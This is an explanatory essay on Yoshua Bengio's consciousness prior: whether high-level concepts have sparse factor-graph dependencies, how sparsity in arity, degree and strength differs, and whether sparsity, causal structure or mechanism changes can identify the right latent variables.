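# The consciousness prior: do high-level concepts have sparse dependencies?

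## What does the consciousness prior claim, and where did the claim come from?

The consciousness prior is a hypothesis about how the concepts that people put into words, such as "ball", "hand" or "drop", depend on one another. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, proposed it in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017) and rewrote it in December 2019. In the 2019 version, the hypothesis is that many strong rules tie the concepts together, each involving only a few of them. In machine learning, a prior, or inductive bias, is an assumption that makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. Bengio uses "consciousness" narrowly to mean the parts of thinking that people can attend to and report in language, and he leaves aside subjective experience and the notion of self.

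In *Towards compositional understanding of the world by deep learning*, a lecture for Peking University, Bengio (2019) explained the idea with the sentence "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". The sentence mentions very few things, yet anyone who accepts it can predict with near certainty where the ball will end up. In *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2021) drew the same sentence as a diagram with four variables: whether the hand is holding the ball, whether the person drops it, where the ball is beforehand, and where it is afterwards. The diagram leaves out the colour of the ball, the wallpaper and the time of day.

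If a camera films the drop and the variables are instead the brightness values of a million pixels, nobody can state the ball's fall as a rule about a handful of them. Which pixels change when the ball lands depends on where the camera stands, how the light falls and where the hand was, so a rule for any one pixel would have to include a great many others. Bengio (2020) wrote in *Priors for Semantic Variables* that the variables that language refers to seem to have peculiar characteristics that images and sounds do not share. Strong rules with few variables exist only when the variables are the right ones, and Bengio hopes that a learner can find the right ones by searching for variables that allow such rules.

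### Factors and factor graphs

To state the hypothesis exactly, Bengio borrows a standard device from probability theory. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. For three yes/no variables it amounts to a list of eight numbers that sum to one; for thirty, the list has over a billion entries. A factor graph describes the same distribution in pieces. Each piece, or factor, is a function that takes some of the variables as input and returns a score, high for combinations of values that go well together and low for those that do not. To get the probability of a full combination, one multiplies the scores and rescales:

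$$P(S) = \frac{\prod_j f_j(S_j)}{Z}$$

Here $S$ is the set of all variables $V_1, \ldots, V_n$; $S_j$ is the subset that enters the $j$-th factor; $f_j$ is that factor's scoring function; $\prod_j$ is the product over all factors; and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The graph has one kind of node for variables, another for factors, and a line from each factor to every variable that enters it.

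An example with invented numbers has three yes/no variables: someone drops the ball (D), the ball is on the ground a second later (G), and there is a thud (T). The first factor links D and G. It gives 99 if the person drops the ball and it ends up on the ground, 1 if the person drops it and it does not, and 50 for either outcome if nobody drops it. The second factor links G and T, and gives 9 if they have the same value and 1 if they differ. The products of the two scores add up to 2,000 over all eight combinations, which is $Z$. The combination "dropped, on the ground, thud" then has probability 99 × 9 / 2,000, or about 0.45. If someone drops the ball, the probability is 0.99 that it ends up on the ground and about 0.89 that there is a thud. D and T depend on each other only through G, because no factor contains both.

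The factor between D and G is strong because anyone who knows that the ball was dropped has little uncertainty left about where it is. Bengio expects most factors to be like this. He also expresses the point in terms of energy, which is low where probability is high. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of scores into a sum, with one term per factor. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a work on learning to sample from such distributions, uses this form. With the numbers above, the energy is about 4.6 lower if the dropped ball lands than if it stays in the air. Bengio calls this a "strong dip" and thinks that a factor without one would not be worth including.

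Strength matters because small factors are easy to construct. In *Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs* (2026), for example, two-variable "smoothing" factors constrain neighbouring variables to be close in value. One could place such a factor on each pair of adjacent pixels in an image, but these factors would predict little beyond the fact that a pixel tends to resemble its neighbour.

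The revised hypothesis concerns all the high-level variables that a person has in mind, remembers or might yet think of. A high-level variable is a quantity of the kind that a word or short phrase names. The hypothesis is that the joint distribution of these variables has a factor graph in which every factor involves few variables and most factors are strong. "Sparse" here refers to the small number of variables in each factor. A single variable may still enter many factors, since people drop balls but also throw, buy and lose them.

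The hypothesis allows concepts to depend on one another. Much earlier research on "disentangling", which tries to get a neural network to represent each underlying concept separately, had assumed that the concepts were independent. Bengio's counterexample is "knife" and "fork", which go together. He wants concepts that a learner can tell apart but that still combine into probable statements.

Bengio expects attention to explore only the parts of the graph that matter for the current goal, and he does not suppose that a brain or a machine stores the whole graph. He also thinks that new factors may be created on the fly, as observation, reasoning or imagination requires them. This makes the hypothesis harder to test than it looks from the formula, which takes the list of factors as given.

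Bengio's evidence is indirect. Sentences contain few words, and so do the facts and rules of classical symbolic AI, the older tradition that wrote knowledge as explicit logical statements. People state such things only when they have something definite to say. It is open to dispute whether short sentences show that concepts have few dependencies or whether people simply leave the other dependencies unstated.

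### From a large state to a small thought

A factor graph describes what a learner believes. Bengio also proposed a mechanism for using such beliefs, which drew on global workspace theory. This is a family of theories of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s and that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others have developed. According to these theories, many specialised processes run in the brain without awareness, and a few items at a time enter a limited store called the workspace. In this account, a person is aware of whatever is in the workspace at that moment, and the brain broadcasts it to all the processes, where it influences perception, memory and decisions.

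Bengio combines this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. "System 1" is quick and intuitive, as when someone sees at a glance that a picture contains a dog. "System 2" is slow and works in steps that people can describe in words. Bengio thought that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, already handled System 1 well, and he intended the prior for System 2.

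The machinery works in time steps. At step $t$ the learner receives an observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, and an encoder $F$ combines it with what went before:

$$h_t = F(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The result, $h_t$, is the unconscious state. It is very large and holds everything that could come to mind, ideally with each high-level variable in a separate element. An attention mechanism $C$, which weighs the elements by their relevance in context, then picks out a handful:

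$$c_t = C(h_t, c_{t-1}, m_{t-1}, z_t)$$

This small set, $c_t$, is the conscious state and corresponds to a single thought. The choice depends on the previous thought $c_{t-1}$, the contents of memory $m_{t-1}$ and random noise $z_t$. Because of the noise, the same situation can lead to different thoughts, which helps a learner try out several interpretations or plans. Another function, $m_t = M(m_{t-1}, c_t)$, updates the memory and may add the new thought to it.

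The last component is the verifier, $V(h_t, c_{t-k})$. It compares a thought from $k$ steps earlier with the present state and returns a number that indicates how well they agree, such as an estimate of the probability that the earlier statement is true. Suppose an agent watches a pile of blocks near the edge of a table, and its conscious state amounts to "the pile will fall off". The verifier can check this once the blocks have come to rest. The agent could not have predicted where each block would lie, let alone the value of each pixel, but it did not need to. Bengio uses this example to show why a learner should make its predictions about concepts, because a few facts about the future are easy to foresee even though much of its detail is too uncertain to predict.

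For the check to work, each element of a thought must have a name, which Bengio calls a key, as well as a value. If a learner predicts the wrong position for the ball and has no separate label for "position of the ball", it may fail to match the prediction with the observation that refutes it, and so fail to learn from its mistake. He also imagines another network that would turn a conscious state into a sentence. Sentences from a teacher would then push the encoder towards concepts that have words.

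Bengio leaves open which objective should train the attention mechanism. The mechanism selects some variables $B$ and predicts others, $A$. One can train the predictions by increasing $\log P(A \mid B)$, the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true value of $A$. But an attention mechanism trained on the same objective would learn to select pairs where $A$ follows trivially from $B$. For example, an agent could score very well by repeatedly predicting that a wall will still be there. Bengio suggests that the rewards an agent earns by acting on its thoughts could help, together with some pressure towards variety in what it attends to. The paper reports no experiments. Bengio recommends toy problems without language input, so that researchers can see whether the training objective alone leads a learner to the right concepts.

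Bengio treats the limit on the number of elements in $c_t$ as a restriction on how a learner computes with its beliefs, and the limit on the number of variables in each factor as a restriction on the beliefs themselves. If every rule involves few variables, a small conscious state is enough to apply one rule at a time. But a small conscious state does not imply that every rule involves few variables. A computer processor handles two or three numbers per instruction, and with enough instructions it can still compute a function of a million variables.

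### How the claim changed

Bengio added the factor graph later and doesn't mention it in the September 2017 text. In that earlier version, the prior is that a few elements of the current state, selected by attention, can form a statement that is probably true or useful for making decisions. Bengio's undated talk abstract, *From Deep Learning of Disentangled Representations to Higher-level Cognition*, also uses this version and describes conscious thoughts as "low-dimensional objects with a strong predictive or explanatory power". The earlier version is a claim about individual thoughts. It requires that some small sets of concepts yield good predictions, but it doesn't specify how all the other concepts are related. A world in which nearly everything depended on everything else could still contain a few simple facts like the one about the ball.

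Before Bengio's own revision, *Neural Consciousness Flow* (May 2019) extended the prior to graph-structured representations. It modelled a thought as a few selected nodes and the edges between them. The graph organised a neural network's computation and step-by-step reasoning, but it was not a hypothesis about the joint distribution of concepts.

By October 2019, Bengio's lectures included the hypothesis about the joint distribution. In his Peking University slides, under the heading "Why do I call it a Prior?", he gives the example of the ball, connects it with a sparse factor graph, and adds that each factor captures an independent piece of knowledge. The revised paper followed on 1 December. The change made the claim much stronger, because it now covered the dependencies among all the concepts, not only those in a successful thought. Critics could also check the new claim by asking, for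 any set of variables, how many of them a factor needs.

From 2020 onwards, Bengio presented the sparse factor graph as one of several assumptions, including some about how a distribution changes when someone acts on the world. In the 2021 slides, he added that a rule should carry over to new objects, so that what holds for dropping a ball also holds for a phone and even for an imaginary "ZOG". In work from 2020 to 2022, he and his collaborators also assumed that high-level variables play causal roles and that a change in circumstances alters only a few of them. They gave the factors a direction, treating some variables as causes and others as effects, whereas the 2019 formula has no direction. If a system that adopts several of these assumptions performs well, its success does not show which of them helped.

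### Three readings

Bengio's own words support at least three readings of the claim, and he moves between them without always marking the change.

On the first reading, the claim is about the world. Bengio writes that the constraint on the factor graph "is about the underlying beliefs about the world", and beliefs are of little use to a learner unless they are roughly right. But he calls the joint distribution "a very rough approximation of the world", which agents build to help them plan, reason and imagine, and in his 2019 slides he describes the system 2 model as coarse and imperfect. So the world need only be close enough to sparse for the approximation to be useful, and Bengio does not say how close that is.

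The second reading is about minds. One of Bengio's 2021 slides includes the question "Why a bottleneck?", referring to the limit on what can enter the workspace. A manuscript page reproduced in the same slides attributes the limit to an assumption about the joint distribution between high-level concepts. On that account, sparse dependencies come first and explain why a small workspace is enough. But Bengio and his collaborators have also suggested that evolution limited the size of working memory first, and that this may have enforced the sparsity of the factor graph. If so, people might think and talk in small rules whatever the world was like, and the brevity of their sentences would be evidence about their memories rather than about the world. The two accounts are compatible if evolution settled on a small workspace because small rules worked, but that explanation needs independent evidence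 that they do.

The prior can also be read as a piece of engineering. Bengio calls it "one of many tools to constrain the learner towards better high-level representations". He proposes judging such ideas by whether they help machines learn from fewer examples and cope better with situations that differ systematically from their training.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
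| The world: a few strong links among concepts capture most of what there is to predict | In real data on high-level variables, small factors predict about as well as models that allow many-way interactions | Good predictions keep requiring many concepts at once, whichever concepts one chooses |
| The mind: limited working memory makes people think in small rules | People rely on few variables even where the use of more would serve them better | People readily learn and use many-way dependencies when a task calls for them |
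| The design choice: the assumption helps machines learn | Systems with the assumption need less data, or handle new situations better, than otherwise equal systems without it | The advantage disappears in fair comparisons, or as data and networks grow |

A false assumption can still help a learner. For example, a straight line fitted to ten noisy measurements often predicts the eleventh better than a curve through all ten, even when the true relation is slightly curved. An assumption can also be true but useless to an engineer, if a large enough network with enough data finds the small rules on its own.

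## What does it mean for dependencies to be sparse?

Goyal and Bengio (2020) point out in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that any joint distribution can be written as a factor graph, at worst with a single factor that contains every variable. The hypothesis is therefore substantive only because of the word "sparse", which could refer to three quantities: the number of variables a factor links (its arity), the number of factors a variable enters (its degree), and how well a factor lets someone predict some of its variables from the others (its strength).

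In these terms, Bengio asked in 2019 for strong factors with low arity, but he set no limit on degree. Goyal and Bengio note that relations in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", often have only two arguments. They expect some factors to need more than two, "but probably not a lot more". Neither text rules out direct links between every pair of concepts.

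### Thirty concepts

For 30 yes/no concepts, such as whether it is raining, whether the street is wet and whether the bus is late, a full table of the joint distribution has $2^{30}$ entries. The entries sum to one, so filling in the table requires $2^{30} - 1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$ probabilities.

Suppose instead that 45 factors, each with three concepts, describe the distribution. A factor with three yes/no concepts has eight entries, for a total of 360. On average, a concept appears in 4.5 factors and is directly linked to at most nine other concepts.

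If there is instead one factor for every pair of concepts, the 435 factors have four entries each, or 1,740 in total. That is still far fewer than a billion, and the arity has fallen from three to two, but each concept now shares a factor with all 29 others.

| Description of the 30 concepts | Entries | Arity | Degree | Direct links per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor with all 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 1 | 29 |
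| 45 factors with three concepts each | 360 | 3 | 4.5 on average | at most 9 on average |
| A factor for every pair | 1,740 | 2 | 29 | 29 |
| A chain of 29 pairs | 116 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 30 factors with one concept each | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Low degree is not enough without low arity. In the first row, every concept enters only one factor, but that factor is the full table. Many statisticians use a simpler diagram, the Markov network, which leaves out the factors and draws a line between any two variables that share one. The first and third rows look identical in a Markov network. Abbeel, Koller and Ng (2012), in *Learning Factor Graphs in Polynomial Time & Sample Complexity*, use factor graphs for this reason. They prove that an algorithm can learn a factor graph from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the proof requires limits on both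 the size of the factors and the number of other variables linked to those in a factor. Bengio's definition includes only the limit on factor size.

Sometimes a factor with three variables is unavoidable. For example, a staircase lamp with a switch at each end is on when the two switches are in different positions. If both switches are equally likely to be up or down, the position of one gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it. Factors over pairs of these three variables cannot reproduce this, whatever their scores. In other cases, a large factor adds little to the smaller ones. Abbeel and colleagues define their factors so that each covers only the interactions that its smaller parts leave over, and they remark that large factors of this kind often have almost no effect in practice, though they do not measure this.

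### One strong link or many weak ones

Suppose a factor raises the probability that the bus is late from 50% to 95%. One measure of its effect is the drop in uncertainty, from 1 bit to about 0.29, where a fifty-fifty question has one bit and a settled question has none. Another is the rise in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", from 0 to about 2.9. Log-odds are convenient because the contributions of separate factors add up when the other concepts are known.

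A weak link that adds 0.2 to the log-odds moves the probability from 50% to 55% and leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Hardly anyone would state it as a rule. But 29 weak links that point the same way add 5.8, twice as much as the strong factor. On their own they raise the probability from 50% to 99.7%, and they would outweigh the strong factor if it pointed the other way.

This is the extreme case. If each weak link is equally likely to push the prediction up or down, independently of the rest, their total effect is typically only about 1.1 in either direction, and the strong factor usually outweighs it. So it is safe to ignore weak links only if they mostly cancel out, and we can't tell whether they do from the strong rules.

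Research on nerve cells in the retina gives a real example of links that matter together. In the model of *The structured ‘low temperature’ phase of the retinal population code*, the pattern and strength of the correlations between cells entirely determine the collective state of the population. These correlations are no stronger than those reported in higher visual areas of the brain. Nerve cells are not concepts, so the example only makes the possibility more concrete.

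Taken literally, Bengio's condition that most factors be strong rules out a web of weak links. But he also thinks of the graph as a rough approximation of the world, which might leave out weak links that together have a large effect. A sparse graph of strong factors could then contain only true rules and still predict badly.

Bengio describes a strong factor as one that makes "low-entropy predictions", meaning predictions with little uncertainty. But these predictions need to be compared with those made without the factor. Suppose the probability of a fire in a particular house today is 0.1%, and a smoke alarm multiplies the odds by 19, just as the strong factor did for the bus. The probability of a fire rises to about 1.9%, and the uncertainty rises from 0.01 bits to 0.13. The uncertainty was lower without the alarm because fires are rare. If we judged factors only by the final uncertainty,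 a factor with no effect would therefore count as strong. The change in log-odds is the better measure for rare events.

### Independence, activation and change

If the 30 concepts were independent, each would have a factor to itself, as in the last row of the table. Bengio rejects independence for "knife" and "fork", and Goyal and Bengio reject it for "table" and "chair", whose relationships they describe as strong but sparse. A sparse graph implies conditional independence, which is weaker. Two concepts that share no factor are independent once we know the value of every concept directly linked to one of them. In the earlier example of the ball, the drop and the thud are independent once we know whether the ball is on the ground.

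A sparse graph can still produce correlations between all concepts, because concepts can influence each other through intermediate ones. Finding such correlations therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis. For example, the 30 concepts could form a chain in which each is true half the time and has the same value as the next one 95% of the time. Neighbours would then have a correlation of 0.9, and concepts ten steps apart would still have one of about 0.35. All 435 pairs would have some correlation, although no concept would be directly linked to more than two others.

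Sparse activation means that few concepts are in use at a given moment, as in Bengio's small conscious state. It can occur even when dependencies are dense. Suppose that exactly three of the 30 concepts are in use at any time and that all sets of three are equally likely. Each concept then has a 10% probability of being in use, which falls to 2 in 29, or about 7%, if we learn that another concept is in use. The limit on activation therefore makes every concept depend on every other. Conversely, all the concepts in the chain could be in use at once without adding any links.

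Sparse change concerns what happens when circumstances differ. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, a review that Bengio co-wrote, state it as the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis. They start from a causal description of the joint distribution:

$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \mathbf{PA}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{PA}_i$ is the set of direct causes of $X_i$, and each conditional distribution $P(X_i \mid \mathbf{PA}_i)$ is a mechanism that produces one variable from its causes. The hypothesis is that small changes in the joint distribution tend to show up in only a few of these mechanisms and "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously".

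Their example uses the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both. If we write the joint distribution as the distribution of altitude times the distribution of temperature given altitude, only the first term has to change between countries. If we start with temperature and predict altitude from it, both terms change. The hypothesis limits how many mechanisms change, but the effects may still spread widely. Swiss stations, for example, also have different temperatures because they are at different altitudes.

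The weather example has only two variables, so the link between them is the only one possible, yet the change is sparse. Conversely, all 29 links in the chain could change when someone moves to another country, and the graph would be as sparse as before. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), an earlier paper by Bengio and others, lists a "sparse causal graph" and "sparse distributional changes" separately. It argues that changes are sparse because an agent can usually alter only one or a few high-level variables at a time. This argument is about how much an action can change, so it would hold even if each of those variables depended on many others.

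Researchers have used the assumption that changes are sparse without relying on Bengio's claim about arity. The method in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) compares data from several environments and scores possible causal graphs, assuming that few mechanisms differ between environments. If the assumption holds, the method provably finds the whole causal structure with high probability. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds the assumption into a statistical model by giving each mechanism its own probability of changing in a new domain and favouring low probabilities. If either method works well, that is evidence that changes are sparse, but it doesn't show how many variables each mechanism involves.

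### Why not one distribution per concept?

In a sparse causal graph, every concept has few direct causes. Such a graph always gives low arity, because the mechanism for a concept with two causes is a factor with three variables. But low arity does not guarantee a sparse causal graph. Suppose all concepts are binary and 29 rules each connect a thirtieth concept to one of its 29 direct causes. Each rule involves only two variables, and the rules have 116 entries in total, whereas a general table for the thirtieth concept given the other 29 needs 536,870,912 probabilities.

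Goyal and Bengio give this kind of case as a reason for treating rules, rather than conditional distributions, as the basic units of knowledge. Many of the rules people put into words can apply to the same variable. Someone might look for food because she is hungry, because guests are coming or because the shop is about to close. With one conditional distribution per concept, the distribution for "looks for food" contains all three rules. A learner that finds out something new about guests then has to revise a distribution that also contains the rules about hunger and closing times, which fits badly with the idea that pieces of knowledge should be independent. With separate factors, the learner can change the rule about guests and leave the others alone.

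Goyal and Bengio also object to requiring that causal graphs have no loops. People reason about quantities in equilibrium, such as voltage and current in a circuit, where each can cause the other. A factor can link the two without ordering them. But Goyal and Bengio don't want to discard causal direction altogether, so they suggest marking each variable in a causal factor as a cause or an effect.

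Undirected factors can become large when several causes produce one effect. Suppose rain and a sprinkler occur independently and either can make a lawn wet. Someone who sees a wet lawn and then learns that the sprinkler was off becomes more confident that it rained. A factor for rain and the lawn and another for the sprinkler and the lawn can't capture this, because they would make rain and the sprinkler independent once the state of the lawn was known. Capturing it requires a factor that contains all three variables. If a concept has ten causes that combine in this way, its factor may need all eleven variables, in which case the undirected form doesn't make the dependencies among them any sparser.

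### One rule for many cases

People rarely learn a separate rule for each individual. "If John is hungry, he looks for food" is an instance of the general rule that any hungry person X will probably look for food. Goyal and Bengio call such a rule a schema or factor template. The learner stores it once and fills in X to fit the situation.

Applied to 30 people, the hunger rule produces 30 small factors, one per person, with no links between them. The rule "For all X and Y, if X eats the last portion, Y does not" is just as short, but because it has two blanks, it connects every pair of people. Thirty people form 435 pairs, as many as in the web of 30 concepts.

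Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014), in *Tractability through Exchangeability*, give an example in Markov logic, a formal language for weighted rules of this type. One rule is that smokers tend to get cancer. The other is that if X smokes and is friends with Y, then Y tends to smoke. The second rule has weight 1.5, so each case in which it holds multiplies the score of a possible state of the world by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

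Thirty people give 30 variables for smoking, 30 for cancer and 900 for friendship, since the notation treats "A is a friend of B" and "B is a friend of A" as separate statements and includes friendship with oneself. The two rules produce 930 factors. No factor connects more than three variables, but each person's smoking variable appears in 60 factors, and any two people's smoking variables share at least one. Niepert and Van den Broeck note that no independencies are left among the smoking variables. *Quantum Enhanced Inference in Markov Logic Networks* (2016) explains that the number of basic statements in a rule determines how many variables it connects, while the number of objects drives the size of the graph. The graph of a social network grows quickly because the number of possible friendships increases with the square of the number of people, as *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*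 (2017) points out.

An even shorter example from Niepert and Van den Broeck has a single rule, again with weight 1.5, which favours states in which X and Y both smoke. Each additional smoker adds 3 to the log-odds that any other person smokes, about as much as the strong factor added for the late bus. So this graph has an arity of two and strong factors, as Bengio requires, but every variable is directly linked to every other. Exact calculations can still be fast without sparse links, because the rule treats everyone alike and the probability of a state therefore depends only on how many people smoke. For 30 people, there are 31 possible totals, compared with over a billion combinations.

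Goyal and Bengio think that it is generally not feasible for a learner to unfold its rules completely, and that it reasons over a small piece of the unfolded graph at a time. This makes it natural to read the hypothesis as a claim that the stored rules are short and that each covers many cases. On this reading, the hypothesis does not limit the number of links between individual people in the unfolded graph, so counting those links would not test it.

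### Links that depend on the context

Some dependencies exist only in certain circumstances. Whether a person gets wet may depend on whether she is indoors, whether it is raining and whether she has an umbrella. In general, three yes/no causes require eight probabilities, one for each combination. But if she is indoors, the rain and the umbrella make no difference, so one probability covers all four indoor combinations, and five probabilities are enough in total.

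Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave this idea a formal definition and used an abstract example with the same numbers. In its simplest form, X and Y are independent in the context $c$ if

$$P(X \mid c, Y) = P(X \mid c)$$

where $c$ is a particular set of values for some other variables. Ordinary conditional independence requires the equation to hold for all the values that those variables can take. An ordinary graph must therefore include a link from rain to getting wet, even though the link has no effect indoors. Such patterns were common enough that, according to Boutilier and colleagues, at least two commercial modelling programs had special features for entering them.

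The rule about smokers also has this property. If two people are not friends, the rule holds whether or not they smoke, so it creates no dependence between them. Suppose we know who is friends with whom, friendships are mutual, and everyone has four friends. Each person's smoking is then directly linked to the smoking of four others, down from 29.

*Graphical Models with Attention for Context-Specific Independence* (Zhou, Lehrach and colleagues, 2021) describes a small gene network whose dependencies differ between two contexts. Gene A produces a protein that switches on gene B. If a compound C is present, it modifies the protein, which then switches on gene D instead. Genes B and D suppress each other. In either context, A switches on only one of the other two genes. The ordinary graph has to cover both contexts, so it links each of the four variables directly to the other three.

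To recover the simpler structure, Zhou and colleagues add two yes/no "attention variables", one for whether A currently acts on B and one for whether it acts on D. One factor connects these to A and C and allows only four of the 16 possible combinations. The other three factors connect two variables each. The largest factor still has four variables, but A is no longer directly linked to B or D. Zhou and colleagues also use attention variables for images. Parts of different objects are independent, but which parts belong together varies from one image to the next, so a fixed graph would have to link all the parts that could ever belong to the same object.

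A similar case with 30 variables arises in conversation. A speaker who says "it is hot" could mean any of 29 objects. Once the listener knows which one, whether the remark is true depends only on that object's temperature. But a graph that covers every possible conversation links the remark to all 29 objects.

These examples fit Bengio's proposal that attention should pick out the part of the graph relevant to the current goal. But if the number of contexts is unlimited, any distribution is sparse within each of them. One could predict the second concept separately for each value of the first, the third for each combination of the first two, and so on up to the thirtieth. Within a context, no prediction would need another variable. This takes 1,073,741,823 numbers, including the first concept's own probability, which is the same number as the full table. A claim about sparsity within contexts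 must therefore limit the number of contexts as well as the arity of the rules.

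## Can sparsity pick out the right concepts?

In the thirty-concept example, the concepts were given. The same data can have a dense graph, a sparse one or no links at all, depending on which variables we choose.

Suppose half the patients at a clinic have flu. Fever, cough, headache, sore throat and fatigue each occur in 90% of the patients with flu and 10% of the others, independently once we know who has flu. If flu is one of the variables, the graph has five links, each a factor with two variables. If nobody records flu, we have to sum over its two values to get the joint distribution of the symptoms, and all ten pairs of symptoms become directly dependent. Consider a patient with a headache and a sore throat but no fatigue. The probability that she has a fever is 89% if she also has a cough and 50% if she doesn't, so fever depends on cough even when the other three symptoms are known.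 An exact description of the symptoms alone also requires factors with four variables instead of two.

A change of variables can also remove links. Let $x_1$ be the height of children of a certain age and $x_2$ their weight, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose they are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. Now replace weight with

$$y = \frac{x_2 - 0.8\,x_1}{0.6}$$

which is how heavy a child is for her height. The covariance of $x_1$ and $y$ is $(0.8 - 0.8)/0.6 = 0$, and for jointly Gaussian variables this means that they are independent. The link has disappeared, although $x_1$ and $y$ together contain exactly the same information as height and weight.

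The sum and the difference of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also independent, and so is any pair we get by rotating the axes of $x_1$ and $y$. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that no amount of data can determine the rotation in a linear Gaussian model. If the variables are not Gaussian and the observations are linear mixtures of them, independence is enough to recover them. This is the basis of independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals.

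The situation is worse when the mixing can be nonlinear, as it is when objects produce an image. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998, with a fuller treatment in 1999) that there are then always infinitely many solutions. For any two continuous variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first, such as a rank. For example, among all images whose first pixel has a given brightness, we can rank the second pixel from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). The ranks are spread evenly whatever the first pixel is, so they are independent of it. We can then rank the third pixel among images that agree on the first two, and so on.

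In this way, a million pixels become a million independent variables, and the graph has no links. One could also start from any other pixel. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), which studies what a learner needs besides independence, calls this result absurd because independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as an underlying component. The dependencies have moved into the rule that converts ranks back into pixels, and that rule is as complicated as the original distribution.

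The claim that the world has sparse dependencies is therefore incomplete until something other than sparsity determines which variables to use. It is false for the five symptoms, true once flu is included, and trivially true for the ranks. A learner that looked only for the sparsest graph would choose variables like the ranks and never find "knife" and "fork", which depend on each other.

### Do names, causes and changes fix the variables?

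Besides sparse dependencies, Goyal and Bengio expect high-level variables to have names and causal roles. They also expect the source of any change to be sparse and localised "in the appropriate semantic space".

Requiring a variable to have a name excludes the rank of the millionth pixel. But Goyal and Bengio note that people can attend to an odd-coloured pixel and describe it, so a variable with a name is not necessarily high-level. The requirement also leaves several candidates, since "weight" and "overweight" are both ordinary words, and "overweight" is closer to $y$.

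Knowing what causes what, and seeing what changes between settings, can sometimes help pick out the right concepts. Suppose height influences weight according to $x_2 = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.6\,e$, where $e$ is independent of height. Then $y = (x_2 - 0.8\,x_1)/0.6$ is just $e$. In a second country with a different diet, height affects weight less, and $x_2 = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.6\,e$. The same formula for $y$ now gives $e - 0.5\,x_1$, which has a correlation of about −0.45 with height, so $y$ and height are no longer independent.

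If children in the second country are heavier by the same amount at every height, $y$ shifts upwards and remains independent of height. Both descriptions then have names and a plausible causal reading, and only one mechanism changes in each. They differ only in that height is linked to weight but not to $y$, so a preference for sparsity favours $y$. Goyal and Bengio's conditions narrow the choice of variables, but whether they leave only one choice depends on which changes occur.

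The phrase "appropriate semantic space" is also somewhat circular, because whether a change is localised depends on the choice of variables, as does the number of links. The conditions can be informative only if they constrain the variables jointly. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) similarly concludes that, in recent theorems, changes across environments can identify the variables if the model restricts which parts of the mechanisms and of the measurement process may change.

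Such theorems concern whether hidden variables are identifiable, meaning that any two models that fit the complete distribution of the data have the same ones, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. The theorems assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they don't establish whether a particular algorithm will find the variables.

### Sparse influence over time

In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues at Bengio's institute proved that his assumption of sparse dependencies among concepts can sometimes be enough to recover the hidden variables. To their knowledge, they were the first to prove this. They name his 2019 paper as an early source of inspiration.

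Their example is a video of a tree, a ball and a remote-controlled robot. The learner sees the images and the commands to the robot, but nobody tells it that there are three objects with positions. In the model, the image at time $t$ is

$$x^t = f(z^t) + n^t$$

where $z^t$ contains the hidden variables, here the three positions, and $n^t$ is noise. The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, so without the noise one could read the positions off the image. The hidden variables at time $t$ must also be independent of one another once the past is known:

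$$p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}) = \prod_i p(z^t_i \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t})$$

where $z^{<t}$ and $a^{<t}$ are the earlier hidden variables and actions. One object can influence another only with a delay, and the model has no links within a time step.

The graph has seven links from one time step to the next. Each object's position depends on its own previous position, which accounts for three. The robot can run into the tree, and the ball can bounce off the tree or be hit by the robot, which makes three more. The last link goes from the remote control to the robot.

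The proof first shows, without using sparsity, that any model that fits the data has the right variables up to a linear mixture. This step extends earlier work on nonlinear independent component analysis and requires the past to influence the present in sufficiently varied ways. The proof then uses sparsity to rule out the mixtures. Suppose a learner uses the sum and the difference of the tree's and the ball's positions. If the random parts of the two positions have the same variance, the new variables are still independent given the past, so the model remains admissible. But the learner now needs the earlier positions of all three objects to predict either the sum or the difference. To predict the robot, it needs the tree's earlier position, which it can only work out from both the sum and the difference. This raises the number of links from seven to ten, so a learner that fits the data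 with as few links as possible rejects this mixture.

Other mixtures would keep the same number of links. For example, we could leave the tree's position unchanged and replace the ball's position with the sum of the two positions. The assumption of independence given the past rules out this mixture, because the sum contains the random part of the tree's position.

The theorem gives complete recovery only if each hidden variable in the true graph can also be singled out by intersecting sets of three types: the variables that influence a given variable, those that a given variable influences, and those that a given action affects. The tree meets this condition because only the tree influences the tree, the ball because it influences only itself, and the robot because it is the only variable that both influences the robot and is influenced by it. More generally, the condition holds whenever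 every variable influences its own future and no two variables influence each other.

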